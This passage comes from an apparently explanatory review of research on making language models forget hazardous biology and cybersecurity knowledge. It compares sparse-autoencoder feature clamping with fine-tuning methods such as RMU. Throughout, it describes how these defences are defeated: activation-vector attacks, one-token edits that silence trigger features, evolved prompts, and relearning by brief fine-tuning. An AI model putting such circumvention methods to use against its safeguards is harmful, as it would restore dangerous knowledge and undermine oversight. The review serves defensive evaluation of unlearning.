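In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to get the same effect without changing weights. They clamped biology features in two small versions of Gemma, Google's open language model, setting each one to a fixed value whenever it was active. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The older Gemma answered 172 of the 1,273 biology questions this consistently.

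Setting a feature to zero had almost no effect. In the case study, the model still assigned more than 99% probability to the right answer with a relevant feature at zero. Clamping the feature between −10 and −15 lowered that probability, and by about −20 the model assigned an equally high probability to a wrong answer. Other features and the reconstruction error probably carry enough of the same information to compensate for a missing feature, which would also explain why SAeUron needs negative multipliers.

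Clamping 10 to 20 features stopped the newer Gemma from correctly answering a large share of the biology questions. But the side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's. Clamping did more damage to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions, though apparently less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the editing method would have to change a lot before the approach could compete with fine-tuning.

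They also tested whether the direction of the push mattered by clamping a randomly chosen feature, instead of the biology feature itself, whenever a biology feature became active. This caused much less unlearning in the newer model but worked just as well in the older one. In the older model, the biology features therefore seem to have served mainly to detect when to intervene, and the large negative push did the damage whatever its direction.

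Gentler edits can reduce the side effects. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that an activation came from the unwanted concept and multiply the activation by 1 − p. For example, an activation of 3.0 that is 80% likely to come from the concept becomes 0.6. This scaling was more selective on autoencoder features than on the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, whereas zeroing was more selective on features in only 19 of 40. Their tests used text categories, such as types of news story, and measured precision. An edit that spares ambiguous activations could well be easier to attack.

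### Conditional clamping

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) responded to Farrell and colleagues' pessimism in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They noticed that feature activity is rarely exactly zero, so a rule that acts on any positive activity acts too often. Their first method, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly. Their second, Refusal Clamp, uses the biology features only as a trigger. If any of them passes the threshold, it sets one other feature, associated with refusals, to a large negative value.

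| Method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | General questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two columns by rescaling each score so that guessing scores zero, then multiplying the share of general knowledge kept by the share of biology knowledge lost. Refusal Clamp gets 0.823 and RMU gets 0.807. That lead is too small to mean much, especially because they trained RMU to preserve ordinary encyclopedia text but chose Refusal Clamp's features by comparing dangerous biology with safe biology. They acknowledge that this probably gives their method a slight advantage on subjects related to biology.

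Khoriaty and colleagues tested both RMU and Refusal Clamp by searching for a string of 32 tokens (words or word fragments) that would make the model answer one randomly chosen question. The model kept producing gibberish under both methods. They take their failure against RMU as a sign that the search was too weak, not as proof of robustness, because other researchers had already broken established unlearning methods with more computing power.

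Wang and colleagues ran one of the few side-by-side tests, though they used reworded questions instead of an optimised search. They rewrote each cybersecurity question in four ways, for example as a hypothetical or as part of a short story. A model with one suppressed feature scored 29.9% on the original questions and between 33% and 42% on the rewrites, while a model fine-tuned with RMU stayed near chance. The undefended model had scored 37.6% on the originals, so the suppression had little or no visible effect for some rewrites.

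This favours fine-tuning, but the ablation was poor. It lowered the model's MMLU score from 56.8% to 35.8% and its scores on tests of arithmetic and truthfulness to zero, whereas RMU left all three fairly close to the original. The ablation may have used the wrong feature, since it damaged the model this badly without blocking the hazardous answers.

### Behaviour that returns after the clamp

In June 2026, Cui, Shen and Yang published a much harder test in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*. They count a case as valid only if the original model shows a behaviour and the clamp suppresses it. Their attacker can inspect the whole model but can't change its weights, remove the clamp or choose different features to clamp. The attacker uses gradients to find a vector for each example, then adds it to the activation just after the clamp has acted. To stop the search from simply undoing the clamp,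 Cui and colleagues restrict it to directions that should leave the clamped features unchanged.

| Suppressed behaviour | Valid cases | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on WMDP biology | 91 | 90 |
| Choosing the right name to complete a sentence | 37 | 37 |
| Answering harmful requests, AdvBench | 24 | 23 |
| Answering harmful requests, HarmBench | 43 | 43 |

In another test, which uses a classifier to read a text's category from the activations, the category returned in 74.9% of cases on average.

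On WMDP, the clamped features did not change. On the harmful requests, where the clamp raises refusal features to make the model refuse, they changed by about 11% to 13% of their size. Clamping a much broader set of refusal features barely helped, and the attack still succeeded in 42 of 45 cases.

These recovery rates probably overstate how much the attacks recovered. For the harmful requests, a response counts as "recovered" if it doesn't open with a refusal or warning. Only 15 of the 24 AdvBench responses and 19 of the 43 HarmBench responses resembled the original model's. On WMDP, the search minimises the model's error on the correct letter, so the attacker supplies the answer. A freely chosen vector might push the model to "C" whether or not it knows why C is right, much as carefully computed starting noise can make an untrained image network reproduce a picture. Steering toward a wrong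 letter would be a useful control. If that worked just as often, the 90 out of 91 result would be weak evidence that the knowledge survived.

An attacker who can only write prompts can't do this. The vector is inserted after the clamp, and the search can adjust every element of it freely. A prompt acts through the earlier layers, which can produce only some of the possible activations, and the result must then pass through the clamp. Anyone who can insert vectors into a running model can usually switch off the clamp too, so the experiment is useful for diagnosing the clamp but isn't a realistic attack on a hosted service.

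The result helps diagnose why clamping fails. Each clamped feature blocks one direction, but an activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the layers after the clamp evidently respond to many of the others. Cui and colleagues also traced which part of the added vector restored the behaviour in the AdvBench cases. Changes to other features mostly failed to restore it. The part that the autoencoder can't reconstruct, which their clamp passes on unedited, was almost as effective alone as the whole vector. They suggest that stronger defences should monitor this part, because clamping more features wouldn't cover it.

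### Silencing a feature with one token

Text alone can defeat a clamp if it keeps the trigger from firing. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how easily this happens, using a gradient search that could replace or add just one token, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. In their four scenarios, the attacker tries either to move a text's features away from their original state or to make them resemble those of an unrelated text, and targets either the whole set of active features or one chosen feature.

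For whole sets of features, one token cut the overlap with the original features to between 20% and 30%, or nearly doubled the overlap with those of the unrelated text. For single features, the search could turn more than 60% of those tested on or off, with a success rate of about 90% for turning them off. It consistently failed only at turning on the least active features, many of which probably never fire for any input.

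The attack barely changed what the model's own activations represented. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect a broad concept in those activations, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attack, the classifiers missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. So the autoencoder's features can stop activating while the model still represents the concept, and a conditional clamp would then fail to block the answer.

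Ordinary rewording didn't have this effect. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between feature sets by about 30%, but none of the individual features the researchers tracked switched on or off. A developer who tested a clamp only with paraphrases could therefore conclude that its trigger was reliable.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack that defeats an ablation. They read the features at the end of a text, after a fixed phrase, and attacked them one at a time. A clamp typically monitors several features at every token, so an attacker would have to suppress all of them wherever they matter and still get a correct answer. The search also needs the model's gradients, though text found on one model had some effect on the feature sets of others.

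*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIA, a method with a less fragile trigger. ARIA uses the features only for detection and doesn't change the activations. It records how often each feature has fired, its peak so far, and its peak over the first 64 tokens of the response. A small classifier combines these records, and if its score passes a threshold, the system answers "I don't know". Once a feature fires strongly, its recorded peak stays high, so silencing it at a single token isn't enough. On WMDP cybersecurity, ARIA produced more forgetting than the weight-based methods and kept MMLU within 1% of the original.

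ARIA also has a guarantee, under the assumption that its response never leaks anything once triggered:

average leakage ≤ (share of hazardous cases the detector misses) × (maximum leakage)

If the detector misses 1% of hazardous cases, average leakage is at most 1% of the maximum. But that average covers only the kind of hazardous text the developer sampled. The miss rate could be 100% for a prompt chosen to fool the detector, so the guarantee is weakest against an attacker who searches for such prompts. Li, Duan and colleagues report that forgetting changed by less than 1% under three attacks, but these attacks target the weights and the decoding process.

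### Relearning and other tampering

Fine-tuned models have a different weakness, the relearning attack, in which someone briefly trains the unlearned model on related text and checks whether the knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on WMDP, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and the one unlearned with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. In *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025), the original model averages about 55% on the two subjects, 30 points above guessing, so a modest amount of training seems to have undone most of the unlearning.

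Some models in the TRIAGE test regained little of the removed knowledge, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities, much as gradient ascent damages image models. High scores before an attack don't predict resistance to it. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that far outperformed its rivals at forgetting 1% of a set of fictional authors, but reports that this method and a competing one both degrade under relearning.

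Studies disagree about how closely fine-tuning data must relate to the removed knowledge to restore it. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that fine-tuning easily reverses unlearning, even with small or loosely related datasets. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested two variants of representation misdirection and found that a few relevant examples fully restored the knowledge, while irrelevant ones did not. Training on hazardous text from one of two fields also restored knowledge of the other.

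*Beyond Forgetting* reports that an attacker can often restore an unlearned model's accuracy to near its original level without retraining, by pruning weights or removing the direction that unlearning added. To find that direction, the attacker compares the unlearned model's activations with the original's, and someone who has the original doesn't need the attack. Still, the result helps in judging Cui and colleagues' work. Researchers with access to internal activations can restore behaviour suppressed by either RMU or a clamp, so Cui and colleagues' findings don't show that ablation is the weaker of the two under that kind of access.

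Prompts alone also recover knowledge from fine-tuned models. *REBEL* (2026) used one language model to evolve prompts against unlearned Llama models, testing them on 100 WMDP biology questions. The Llama models scored near chance on the standard questions, but the evolved prompts still extracted knowledge that unlearning had supposedly deleted. The model that wrote the prompts also judged the answers, so lenient judging may have inflated the success rate. Even so, the result makes it less reassuring that a suffix search failed in the WMDP team's test, which used only two questions.

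Khoriaty and colleagues point out that an attacker with the weights can simply delete a clamp. The TRIAGE results suggest that undoing RMU takes only a little more effort.

### Features as a guide for changing weights

Some researchers use features to decide how to change the weights, so that the defence is part of the file and has no separate switch. Ashuach and colleagues' method, CRISP, first selects features that fire more often and more strongly on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. It then fine-tunes the model with the loss

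loss = α · (activity of the selected features on hazardous text) + β · ‖ h − h_orig ‖² on harmless text + γ · ‖ h − h_orig ‖² on a few fluent sentences about the topic

The first term trains the model to keep those features inactive. The other two keep its activations close to the original model's, so it can still write sensibly about ordinary biology.

| Model and method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | Harmless biology | MMLU |
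|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |

CRISP unlearns about as much as RMU and retains considerably more harmless biology knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues leave open whether it resists attack, and there is some reason for concern because the loss rewards inactive features. The one-token experiments show that features can be inactive while a model still represents the concept. Fine-tuning could therefore lower the loss by moving the knowledge into directions that the autoencoder doesn't capture.

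Wang and colleagues' method, SSPU, keeps RMU's loss but changes the target vector. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text toward a random vector, which may overlap with the hazardous features by chance. SSPU first projects that vector onto the directions of the features least active on hazardous text. It also penalises weight changes outside the directions of the most active features, which limits damage to other capabilities. In the newer of the two Gemma models that Farrell and colleagues used, SSPU lowered the cybersecurity score to 23.9%, compared with 27.1% for RMU, and reduced arithmetic performance less.

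SSPU also did best on the four sets of reworded questions, where it never scored above 25%. RMU averaged about three points higher and the single-feature ablation about 14 points higher. This supports changing the weights, at least as a defense against simple rewording. Relearning would be a more demanding test. SSPU may well be as easy to reverse as RMU, because it still works by misdirecting activations.

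### What carries over to image models

Cui and colleagues' finding about the reconstruction error probably applies to SAeUron, if its code adds that error back. The recovery rates don't carry over, because they depend on a vector that no user could insert, and because an image model has no equivalent of the four answer letters that an attacker can push a language model toward.

The one-token result matters most for defences that read features from the prompt and act only when they detect something, such as Interpret-then-Deactivate. It matters less for Concept Steerers, which subtracts the same amount from every prompt, so there is no detection step to evade. SAeUron falls between the two because it uses a threshold but checks the emerging picture at 256 positions over 50 steps. A small change to the prompt would have to keep the feature below the threshold at most of those points while the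 model still drew the object.

HiRM, the image defence that edits the text encoder, closely resembles RMU because it also trains activations toward random vectors. The relearning results suggest that a little training would undo HiRM too.

Hazardous knowledge is also broader than most of the concepts in image tests. SAeUron needs far more features for nudity than for a style, and it largely fails on violence and hate. A field such as virology covers many separate facts, and each of Farrell and colleagues' features affected only some of the questions. Strong results on styles are therefore a poor guide to how well ablation would contain dangerous knowledge, and its failures on WMDP are weak evidence about whether it can keep a style erased.
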